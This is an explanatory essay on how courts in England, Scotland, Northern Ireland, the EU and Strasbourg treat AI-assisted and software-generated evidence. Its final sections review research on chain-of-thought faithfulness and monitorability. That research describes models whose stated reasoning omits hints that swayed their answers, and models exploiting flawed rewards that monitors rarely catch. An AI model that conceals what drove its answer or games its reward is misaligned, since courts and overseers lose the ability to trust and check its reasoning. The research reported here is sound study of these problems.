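The Forensic Science Regulator oversees forensic work for the criminal courts in England and Wales. A 2021 Act gave the Regulator legal powers. The statutory code of practice, which took effect in October 2023, requires laboratories to validate a method before using it in casework, whether a person or a program makes the comparison.

The laboratory first establishes what the method's users, including the court, need and assesses how the method could go wrong. It sets a standard for success, then tests the method on suitable material, compares the results with that standard, and records the method's limits. A laboratory that relies on someone else's validation must still show that the method works when its own staff use it. For the ransom call, this would mean testing the method on short mobile phone recordings from known speakers. After a software update,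 the laboratory would have to consider whether its old results still applied.

These steps cover much of what PCAST wanted, but the code lets laboratories validate their own methods, with outside accreditation as a check.

The code applies only to the forensic activities it specifies, so lawyers would need to check first whether it covers this voice comparison. Breaching the code is not in itself a crime and does not automatically make evidence inadmissible, but a court may take the breach into account. The Regulator can also investigate a laboratory and restrict its work if that work poses a substantial risk to justice. That may prevent more harm than excluding one result, since the same faulty method could affect many cases.

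### The computer that was presumed to work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party offering a computer record to prove that the computer had been working properly. The requirement could be easy to meet. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's recommendation, which left courts with the common-law presumption that the computer was working.

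The worst scandal associated with the presumption that computers work correctly involved Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Horizon showed money missing from branches, and the Post Office prosecuted many of the branches' sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (Dillon) reports over 900 wrongful convictions. Computer Weekly recalls that Peter Fraser examined the software's reliability in a High Court case brought by 555 former sub-postmasters. In 2019, he found that bugs could and did cause false shortfalls.

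To rebut the presumption, a sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that its main technical witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to disclose bugs he knew about.

Even a reliable system can produce many false accusations. Suppose software creates a false shortfall in one branch account in 10,000 each month, and theft causes a real shortfall equally often. The software is right 99.99 per cent of the time, but half of the shortfalls it reports are false. A presumption based on how computers normally behave is therefore unreliable for the unusual results that lead to prosecutions.

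The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) called for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It asked how to define computer evidence, and whether courts should treat ordinary digital material, such as text messages, differently from software-generated evidence. The government blamed the Horizon cases on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, which no presumption can fully prevent. That is partly right, but a duty to prove that Horizon worked would have given the Post Office a reason to look for bugs before trial.

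The call closed in April 2025. In September 2026 the ministry's page still listed no outcome, and the government that issued the call had left office. The presumption therefore appears to remain in force.

Restoring section 69 would not help much with AI evidence. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on probabilistic AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both the old section and the presumption are outdated. The voice program could run as its developers intended and still match the wrong man. Proof that the computer was working would not show how often this happens, so a useful replacement would have to cover error rates as well as malfunctions.

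### Experts in civil cases

Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, courts do most of their screening before an expert writes anything. A party needs the court's permission to use expert evidence, and the court should limit that evidence to what the case reasonably requires. The expert's duty to help the court overrides any duty to the client.

The expert must set out the substance of their instructions in the report, summarise any range of opinion, and say who carried out any test the report relies on. The report ends with a statement of truth in which the expert confirms that the opinions are "true and complete". An expert who has let a chatbot form the opinion would have trouble signing this honestly, and anyone who signs a false statement of truth without an honest belief in it risks proceedings for contempt of court.

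Each side can put written questions to the other's expert. The court can also order the experts to meet and write down what they agree on, what they dispute and why. Such a meeting is a promising way to expose reasoning that an expert took from an AI without understanding it. The economist who could not explain her chatbot's $4.2 million estimate would have to defend it to another economist, without a lawyer guiding the discussion.

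A court can instead appoint a single joint expert for both sides. This saves money and removes the incentive to please one client, but it may leave nobody with similar training to check the work. If a joint expert relies heavily on AI, the parties' written questions become much more important.

### Should experts declare their use of AI?

Part 35 has no specific rule on AI, but the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has proposed one. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), cites a survey of 525 expert witnesses, 20 per cent of whom had used AI in that role. The report proposes that experts explain any use of AI beyond administrative tasks such as transcription, and name the tools.

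The final report, published in October 2026, is narrower. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that experts would declare any AI use that "generated or influenced the substantive content" of their own reports. The declaration would need enough detail for opponents and the court to test the evidence, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Joanna Smith, a High Court judge who co-chaired the working group, expects experts to give the method and explain why AI was appropriate, but to name the tool only in exceptional cases (So, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*, 2026).

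The group was right to care more about the method than the brand. But the new trigger depends on experts noticing that AI influenced them, and an expert who saw a chatbot's answer before forming an opinion may not notice. The interim proposal would have covered that expert whether or not they noticed.

Ordinary witnesses would have to declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements, because a court wants their own recollections. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in written arguments, for which they are already responsible. The October 2025 guidance for judges likewise says that lawyers who use AI responsibly generally need not mention it, depending on the context. Judges may still ask them to confirm that they have checked their citations.

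The final report only makes recommendations, and the committee responsible for civil procedure rules would have to draft the new practice direction. In November, Smith advised expert witnesses to disclose AI use without waiting for it, and warned that those who do not may face searching questions in cross-examination.

### A chatbot's comments left in a report

The clearest English ruling on an expert's use of AI comes from a family court case, *Cornwall County Council v M* (2026). Judge Flexman had to decide on care for three children whose parents had inflicted extensive physical abuse on two of them and an older sibling. An independent social worker wrote five reports on the parents and on relatives who might take the children. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) reports that the social worker did not mention AI in the first.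 In the second, in reply to questions, she said she had made limited use of Microsoft's Copilot, but not for her professional analysis.

Later reports contained passages that Copilot had apparently written to its user. One described a draft as about half the length and "more likely to withstand cross-examination". The social worker had said she reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them, but a careful reading would surely have caught these passages.

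Flexman saw no significant problem with using Copilot to transcribe conversations or correct grammar. He also reasoned that a rule requiring experts to account for a third party's part in a report could apply to AI. But he found that Copilot had influenced a significant part of the expert's work and, according to So, he could not give her evidence considerable weight.

An American court might have excluded the reports. The judge instead gave them less weight, which did less damage here because he also had evidence from the council, the children's guardian and a psychologist, and could explain in writing how he treated each. This approach would have been less reliable if the social worker had been the only expert, or if a jury had been deciding the case.

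### Scotland and Northern Ireland

Scottish courts look more directly at reliability. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), an injury claim by a carer who slipped on an icy path, the UK Supreme Court asked whether a "reliable body of knowledge or experience" supported the expert's evidence. Scotland's criminal appeal court had used a similar requirement in *Young v HM Advocate* (2013) to exclude an analysis that tried to link murders through the killer's behaviour. Scots criminal law also requires corroboration, so a voice match alone could not prove that the suspect made the ransom call.

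Northern Ireland shares much of England's common law but has a stricter rule on expert voice identification. In *R v O'Doherty* (2002), its Court of Appeal held that prosecutors should generally have an acoustic analysis, which measures features of the sound, as well as an expert who has listened to the recordings. The court allowed a few exceptions, such as for a voice with rare characteristics. In *R v Robb* (1991), the English Court of Appeal had accepted evidence from a phonetics expert who relied on listening alone, although most of his colleagues thought that insufficient.

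The English practice directions, the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory powers and Part 35 do not apply in Scotland or Northern Ireland. The 2025 call for evidence on computers also covered only England and Wales.

### Flexible factors or a firm rule

The firm rule in *O'Doherty* kept out a method that most specialists distrusted and that English judges could still admit. But a rule that names a technique can go out of date quickly. The court wrote this one for experts who measure particular features of speech. A neural network also analyses sound, so a prosecutor could argue that it satisfies the rule even if nobody has tested it on phone calls.

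Flexible factors avoid this problem and save time. *Expert Evidence in Criminal Proceedings*, a paper for criminal lawyers, warns that challenges to admissibility should not become automatic. A hearing on every familiar method would make trials more expensive and probably exclude little evidence. The CPS, which runs most prosecutions in England and Wales, also tells its lawyers to judge expert evidence in light of the rest of the case.

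Jurors do not explain their verdicts, so if a judge admits a flawed voice match and leaves the jury to weigh its faults, nobody will know whether the jurors discounted it. *Explaining and trusting expert evidence* argues that jurors must take an expert on trust only as far as is consistent with the prosecution's burden of proof, which includes proving that its scientific techniques are reliable. A judge can easily lose sight of that burden when applying a list of factors with no minimum requirement.

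Even under a firm rule, judges could miss a badly designed study. They can more easily see that a study is missing, so a narrow rule might work better than a full copy of Rule 702. The rule could require proof in jury trials that someone has tested the method on material like that in the case, and leave the other factors to the judge's discretion. The ransom match would then be inadmissible until someone had tested the program on short phone calls, which would cost little compared with a kidnapping trial.

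## How do EU law and European courts treat AI-assisted evidence?

Most courts in the European Union have no separate jury to shield from bad expert evidence. The judges who would screen the evidence also decide the facts, so they normally hear it first and then decide how much weight to give it. The EU has also added a law that regulates AI systems as products before police or courts use them.

### Judges who weigh evidence freely

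German civil judges decide according to their "free conviction" whether a factual claim is true, and must explain their reasoning in the judgment. Criminal judges work in much the same way. This approach, called the free evaluation of evidence, replaced older European rules that fixed the value of evidence in advance, for example by treating two good eyewitnesses as full proof.

The court also chooses the expert. *Handlungsempfehlungen SV Beweis*, a set of recommendations from the Frankfurt bar (Rechtsanwaltskammer Frankfurt), describes the judge's order as the expert's work assignment. The judge should state precisely which facts the expert has to examine, and must normally pick someone a public body has already appointed and sworn in. If the report is inadequate, the judge can question the expert or order a second report.

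France has a similar system. Prosecutors can generally prove an offence by any kind of evidence, and the judge decides according to personal conviction (*intime conviction*). Judges usually choose experts from official lists, and a civil judge may reject the expert's conclusions. Jurors sit in some trials for the most serious crimes, but they deliberate together with professional judges. Since 2012, these courts have had to write down their main reasons for a conviction.

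German courts exclude some expert evidence, mostly because of doubts about the expert's impartiality. The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, ruled in *Ablehnung eines Sachverständigen und Anordnung der Begutachtung durch anderen Sachverständigen* (2023) that judges generally may not use a report once a party has successfully challenged its author. In *Ablehnung des Sachverständigen wegen Überschreitung des Gutachtenauftrags* (2023), OLG München, a Munich appeal court, held that answering questions the court did not ask can be grounds for such a challenge if it favours one side. Criminal courts can also refuse evidence that is "completely unsuitable". The Bundesgerichtshof put lie detector tests in that category in 1998, 75 years after *Frye* excluded an early version in the United States.

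A German judge would probably consider a face match like the one in the *Miles* case. The judge would have to explain in writing why it deserved any weight, and an appeal court could review that explanation. Jurors who misunderstood the match would leave no record of their reasoning. But a judge can give clear reasons for relying on a bad study, and having to write a judgment would not by itself have made the Florida judges notice the missing control group they overlooked.

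### Which tools the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI. For systems it classes as "high-risk", it places detailed duties on providers, who develop or sell a system, and deployers, who use it. *Annex III* lists the high-risk uses. Point 6(c) covers systems that police or prosecutors use to "evaluate the reliability of evidence", and point 8(a) covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Police face searches come under a separate entry for remote biometric identification.

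The EU's executive has published examples for both points, in the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* and the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*:

| What the system does | High-risk under points 6(c) or 8(a)? |
|---|---|
| Checks whether security footage is a deepfake | Yes |
| Assesses whether an informant is credible | Yes |
| Matches marks on a bullet to a database | No |
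| Enhances a blurred image | No |
| Drafts the reasoning of a judgment | Yes |
| Finds precedents by analysing the facts of a case | Yes |
| Transcribes a hearing | No |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence | No |

The Commission reasons that software which matches bullets or sharpens images does not judge whether evidence is reliable. That is a fair reading of the text but a poor guide to risk. A false ballistic match can lead to a conviction as easily as an undetected deepfake can, and the enhancement software in *Puloka* added detail that the camera had not recorded. The timeline example is also doubtful, because a program that leaves out one phone call may change how a judge understands the case.

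The voice program in the English ransom example might not be covered either, because the Act defines biometric identification as a comparison with people whose data is stored in a database. The analyst in that example compared one caller with one suspect.

Some systems on the list are exempt because they only perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for a human assessment or improve work that a person has finished. The Commission's examples include software that compares a judge's draft with the case file and points out facts the draft does not address. General chatbots mostly fall outside the list because classification depends on a system's intended purpose. ChatGPT does not normally become a high-risk system when an expert asks it to write a report.

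The classifications could still change. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission published its guidelines in May 2026 as a non-binding draft and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

### Accuracy, records and human oversight

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. Providers must declare in the instructions both the level and the metrics they used. The choice of metric matters. If a company tests a deepfake detector on 1,000 recordings, 10 of them fake, a detector that labels every recording genuine is right 990 times. The company could advertise 99 per cent accuracy even though the detector missed all 10 fakes. The Article refers to "relevant" metrics, which a regulator could interpret as requiring separate figures for false alarms and missed fakes.

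High-risk systems must also perform consistently and withstand errors and attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these requirements. The shortcomings matter for forensic tools because criminals have a reason to try to fool them.

The EU AI Act also requires automatic logs. For biometric searches, *Article 12* requires the log to record at least when the search took place, which database the system used, which image led to a match and who verified the result. Such a log would probably have shown where the printouts in the *Miles* case came from. But Article 12 does not require the log to include the other candidates or their scores, and the defence needed the candidate lists to learn that one search had ranked Miles eighth.

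The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. That is very short for a murder case, since courts were still dealing with the 2021 Jersey City shooting in 2026. Police must record each face search of stored images in the case file, which will probably outlast the logs. They generally need authorisation within 48 hours for a targeted search, except when initially identifying a suspect from verifiable facts. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally "based solely" on the match. Judge Meredith reached a similar conclusion about arrests in Kentucky.

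Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and overrule it. The rules specifically mention automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Two competent people must separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, even though a mistaken identification by police can put someone in prison.

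Deployers must usually tell people when a high-risk system has helped make a decision about them. For police systems, the Act refers to a separate data protection directive, which lets countries delay or restrict what they tell a suspect.

None of these duties determines whether a court may consider a system's output. According to an explanatory paragraph in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 63*, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other rules. So a court could reject a match from a fully compliant program, or consider one from a program that breached the Act and take the breach into account.

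### When the duties start

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including policing and justice, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to the amendment, technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected.

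Many existing systems will have even longer, because a system already in use when the duties start comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force could therefore install a face recognition program in November 2027 and, if its design stayed the same, use it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

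### The expert who did not get paid

Courts can already act against experts who misuse AI. On 10 November 2025, the regional court in Darmstadt, Germany, refused to pay a professor of oral and maxillofacial surgery €2,374.50 for a report it had commissioned. According to heise online's *Court cancels fee*, the judges concluded that AI had produced essential parts of the report, which the professor had not disclosed. When the judges asked about it, he answered vaguely that overall responsibility remained with him.

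The judges pointed to identical sentence openings, odd repetitions of dates and file numbers, and text made up almost entirely of main clauses. An out-of-place half-sentence, confirming that the report would take an engineer's earlier work into account, looked like a leftover from a chatbot instruction. More seriously, the professor had apparently not examined the plaintiff, and he referred to an accident that had never happened.

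The writing style is weak evidence of AI use, since plenty of experts wrote stiff and repetitive reports before chatbots existed. The half-sentence is better evidence. But the report would have been useless whoever wrote it, because a medical expert who has not seen the patient and describes the wrong events has not answered the court's question. The judges also thought the report's page and a half of substantive explanation justified at most four hours' pay.

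German experts must do the work themselves, though they may use digital tools if they declare them. The court held that experts lose their fee if a machine or another person does a significant part of the work, unless they disclose this and take responsibility for it. Withholding the fee is a simple sanction when the court is the client, but in the Houston explosion case the expert's client was 3M.

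The order has limited value as a precedent because it concerns payment and, according to guidance for experts from the German chamber of industry and commerce (IHK), is not final. It also involved an expert who had barely checked the text. A more careful expert could remove the leftover instructions, correct the account of the accident and still present a chatbot's opinion as a professional judgment. The IHK tells experts to disclose their use of AI and warns that those who hide extensive use could lose their fee or face a fine, and might be liable under civil or criminal law.

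### What a fair trial requires

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg belongs to the Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation that is separate from the EU and includes Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The court enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, which every EU country has joined, so the court's rulings affect criminal trials throughout the EU.

The European Court of Human Rights' main ruling on opaque technical evidence is *Case of Yuksel Yalcinkaya v. Turkiye* (2023). Turkish courts convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, and many others of belonging to the organisation that the authorities blamed for the attempted coup of 2016. The main evidence against him was that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Turkey's intelligence agency had obtained data from the app's server and worked out who the users were.

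That processing could go wrong. In December 2017, Turkish prosecutors acknowledged that other apps had redirected 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without the users' knowledge. Yalçınkaya wanted the raw data to challenge the analysis. Global Law Experts report that the data were not in the case file and that the Turkish courts disregarded his request.

The Strasbourg court found by 16 votes to 1 that the trial was unfair. It leaves admissibility mostly to national law, so it did not require Türkiye to exclude the ByLock data. It considered whether the proceedings as a whole were fair, including whether the defendant had a real opportunity to challenge the evidence. Withholding the raw data put the defence at a disadvantage, and the Turkish courts had not provided enough safeguards to compensate. Such safeguards could include an independent expert's examination of the data or a reasoned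 answer to the defendant's specific doubts. The court applied the same standard to electronic evidence as to any other.

The European court also found, by 11 votes to 6, that Türkiye had punished Yalçınkaya without a proper basis in law. The Turkish courts had inferred almost automatically from his use of the ByLock app that he had knowingly joined a terrorist organisation. Perfect data would not have fixed this, because it could show only that he had used the app. Similarly, the DNA on Gissantaner's gun could not show that he had held it. In 2025 the European court reached the same conclusion about a fair trial for 239 more people (Courthouse News, *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism*, 2025).

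*Yalçınkaya* is about server data, so applying it to a neural network takes some interpretation. A defendant whom police found through a face search could reasonably ask for the original image, the full list of candidates and the program's error rates. If the supplier refused, the judge would have to make up for the missing information, perhaps by letting a neutral expert test the program. Strasbourg Observers, a blog about the court, described the ruling as an opportunity to set general principles for electronic evidence. Without such principles, how much access a defendant needs will depend on the case.

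The EU's own top court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, has been stricter in one situation. In *M.N.* (2024), German prosecutors used messages that French police had intercepted from EncroChat phones with a method they kept secret. The court held that judges must disregard evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to be decisive for the facts. This is the closest EU law comes to an exclusion rule for opaque evidence. But the court was interpreting a directive on evidence that one EU country obtains from another, so the ruling does not automatically cover a face search by a local police force.

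### When a manufacturer withholds evidence

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt new rules on compensation for defective products, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and treat software as a product. They apply only to compensation claims for death, injury, or damage to property or data, so they would not help a criminal defendant. But they address a familiar problem, which is that the company being sued usually holds the best evidence about how its AI works.

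Suppose an AI program reads a patient's scan as clear, and a tumour that was already visible goes untreated for a year. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the claim would go roughly like this:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a radiologist's opinion that the tumour was visible.
2. The manufacturer must then disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets and can order the company to present the material in an understandable form.
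3. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the program was defective.
4. If it does, but the patient still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as she shows that what it presumes is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. A product is also presumed defective if the patient proves that it did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The AI Act contains such rules, but they will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, so the patient would have to rely on existing medical device law before then.

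How much the fourth step helps a claimant depends on what "likely" means. In England, a claimant already needs to show only that a fact is more likely than not. German judges normally have to be almost certain of a fact, even in civil cases, so a presumption that requires less proof could change the result.

The approach has precedents. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling in which the Court of Justice allowed courts to treat pacemakers as defective because their product group failed unusually often, without proof that a particular one was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, it let courts infer a defect and its effects from "serious, specific and consistent" evidence, even without scientific consensus. The 2017 ruling might have helped the families in *Daubert*, but it also makes it easier to blame a product wrongly, because illnesses often appear soon after a vaccination by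 coincidence.

The directive does not guarantee access to source code, which US judges usually refused in the TrueAllele cases, but it puts a manufacturer that keeps information secret at a disadvantage.

### Checking the product or checking the case

Regulating products in advance can affect uses of AI that no trial judge sees. If police arrest someone after a face match and then build the case on other evidence, they would still have to record the search. Finding a fault before sale also protects everyone the police might use the system on, including people who cannot afford an expert.

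The main weakness is that providers often check their own systems. Under the AI Act, the provider of a system that evaluates evidence or assists judges carries out its own conformity assessment. Biometric systems sometimes need an outside assessor. Self-assessment lacks independence, which was much of what PCAST wanted from validation.

A general check also cannot show that a program works on the blurred photograph in a particular case. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* argues that the Act, which follows product safety and data protection law, does not directly address how public authorities can give reasons for decisions based on opaque systems, or how courts can review those decisions effectively. Free evaluation of evidence also depends on reasons. A judge who relies on a match from an opaque program can explain how well the program did in tests, but probably not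 why it matched this face.

Case-by-case testing can examine the particular photograph used in a case, but it comes after the arrest and depends on someone raising a challenge. It would work much better if the defence could use the records that the AI Act requires. The Act lets supervisory authorities request police records of face searches, but it does not give defendants the same right, so their access will depend on national disclosure rules and the right to a fair trial. Judges could encourage disclosure by giving a match no weight when the search log is missing or nobody will reveal the error rate. German and French judges are already free to do this.

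## Can a model's stated reasoning be tested like an expert's?

A language model can write pages of reasons for its answer, whereas a face recognition program returns a score without reasons. Many models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. A court might hope to read this text as it would an expert's report, to see how the data led to the conclusion.

Suppose a hospital is defending a negligence claim, and its expert gives a model the patient's records and tells it that the hospital's consultant thinks the delay in treatment did no harm. The model reaches the same conclusion, and its chain of thought cites two blood tests. A kidney specialist can check whether those tests support the conclusion, but the check will not show whether the tests or the consultant's opinion produced it.

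If the specialist can check the whole argument, it may not matter much whether the model was following the consultant, because the specialist can judge the argument on its merits. It matters a lot when the argument is too long or difficult to check. A model that was following the consultant would probably have found other blood tests to cite if the consultant had blamed the delay.

### Planting a hint

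Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. Researchers often assume that stated reasoning is faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model.

Nobody can yet read a model's reasons directly from its calculations, so researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the prompt:

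1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor prefers option A.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Say a model switches to the hinted option on 200 of 1,000 questions, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of them. The simple faithfulness rate is 25 per cent. But models can give different answers to the same question, so suppose that repeating the questions without hints produces 40 switches to those same options. The hints then caused only about 160 of the switches, and if all 50 acknowledgments belong to those, the rate is

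$$\frac{50}{200-40} \approx 31\%.$$

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests should account for this variation, and that a single run is not definitive evidence.

Chen and colleagues (2025) report the best-known results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests, including a user's suggested answer and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that when hints influenced the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought, which omitted the hint, were longer than the faithful ones, so a judge should not assume that a detailed explanation is truthful.

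Those models are now old, and later results are mostly better. Young tested 12 models with public weights using the same kinds of hint. The rates at which they acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Training a model to reason may help. In a similar test, reported in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without that training.

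An expert who saves only a model's final answer could be depriving the court of the best evidence of what influenced that answer. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Answers are shorter, which may explain some of the gap. The expert may be unable to save the raw chain of thought, however, because developers have reasons to withhold it, including the fear that competitors will train on it.

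### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

A chain of thought can mention the professor's view and then give a supposedly independent argument for the same option. Whether that counts as faithful depends on how it is scored. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 switched answers using a search for telltale phrases, that search plus a panel of three AI judges, and Claude Sonnet 4's judgment of whether the hint was a reason for the answer.

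| Share scored as faithful | Phrase search | Search plus AI panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Hints that appeal to someone's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Hints about how a grader will mark the answer | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, all hints | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |

The methods disagree most about opinions, and a client's opinion is the influence courts most need to detect. In 883 of those cases the panel method found an acknowledgment and Claude did not, while the reverse happened twice. The choice of method also changes the rankings. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 under the panel method and seventh under Claude. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the witness can explain how it was calculated.

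Planted hints may also be losing their value as a test. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Opus 4 used them much less than earlier models. The post defends the method, but a model that ignores a crude hint could still respond to a subtler one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions but justifies it differently each time.

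Tests that use hints can detect only reasons made up after the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two other failures. Writing the text may help the model compute an answer even though the words do not describe the computation. Researchers can test for this by altering steps and seeing whether the answer changes. The wording may also carry information that a reader would miss. If it does, paraphrasing the text should make the model do worse. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published some relevant results or research, but none had reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

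### Asking what would change the answer

Lawyers often test an expert's reasons with hypothetical questions. If a doctor says that a patient's age was decisive, the lawyer can ask what the diagnosis would be for someone twenty years younger. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for models based on the same idea. A model answers a question about, say, a patient's risk of heart disease and explains its answer. Other models then predict its answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. If the explanation is faithful, it should improve the predictions.

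The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, they add 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answer by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that an outsider could not work out from the answer.

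But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, the model chose to swerve into the men, although its original explanation implied that it would again let the car continue.

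These were yes-or-no questions about people described by a short list of facts, so explanations of a long medical record may do worse. In a real case, though, the opponent can test the model directly instead of predicting its answers from the explanation. If the hospital's expert discloses the prompt, the patient's lawyer can delete the consultant's opinion from it, run the model several times and see whether the conclusion changes.

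### Reasoning that a reader can use

Most readers of a model's reasoning may not need it to be perfectly faithful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that a chain of thought is better understood as a scratchpad than as a story about the model's thinking. A scratchpad can reveal a lot without recording everything. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well someone can predict or detect a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning.

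How much a model's stated reasoning reveals depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. Unfortunately, a lawyer's preferred conclusion, like a professor's suggested answer, takes no working out, so a model can much more easily leave its influence out of the text.

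*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides monitorability into legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Coverage is close to what the Supreme Court wanted in *Joiner*, when it held that a court need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's word.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several rival AI companies, calls monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity" in its subtitle. Later work supports the word "fragile". A common measure of monitorability multiplies the share of affected answers that a monitor catches by the share of unaffected answers that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, while one that flags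 every answer scores zero.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can raise or lower this score. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that the score rose by 0.11 early in training on mathematics and then fell by 0.04. Training on tasks with detailed instructions raised it by 0.17 and later by a further 0.03. Models that got better at the tasks did not reliably become easier to monitor.

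The results are worse when training rewards the wrong thing. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models with deliberately flawed rewards. In one task, a model scored pairs of responses that people liked equally, and the reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini. The models learned the bias almost perfectly, yet monitoring scores were 0.04 or lower. In another, models discussed how to stay within a word limit and then wrote up to three times that many words. Across all tasks, the monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the answers that exploited a flawed reward.

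The biased scorer resembles an expert who has learned which conclusions bring repeat business but still writes sincerely about the merits each time. Yan and Hewitt partly fixed the problem by having another model infer from the training record what the reward favoured, then adding that description to the prompts. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. This fix requires access to the training record, which a court is unlikely to have.

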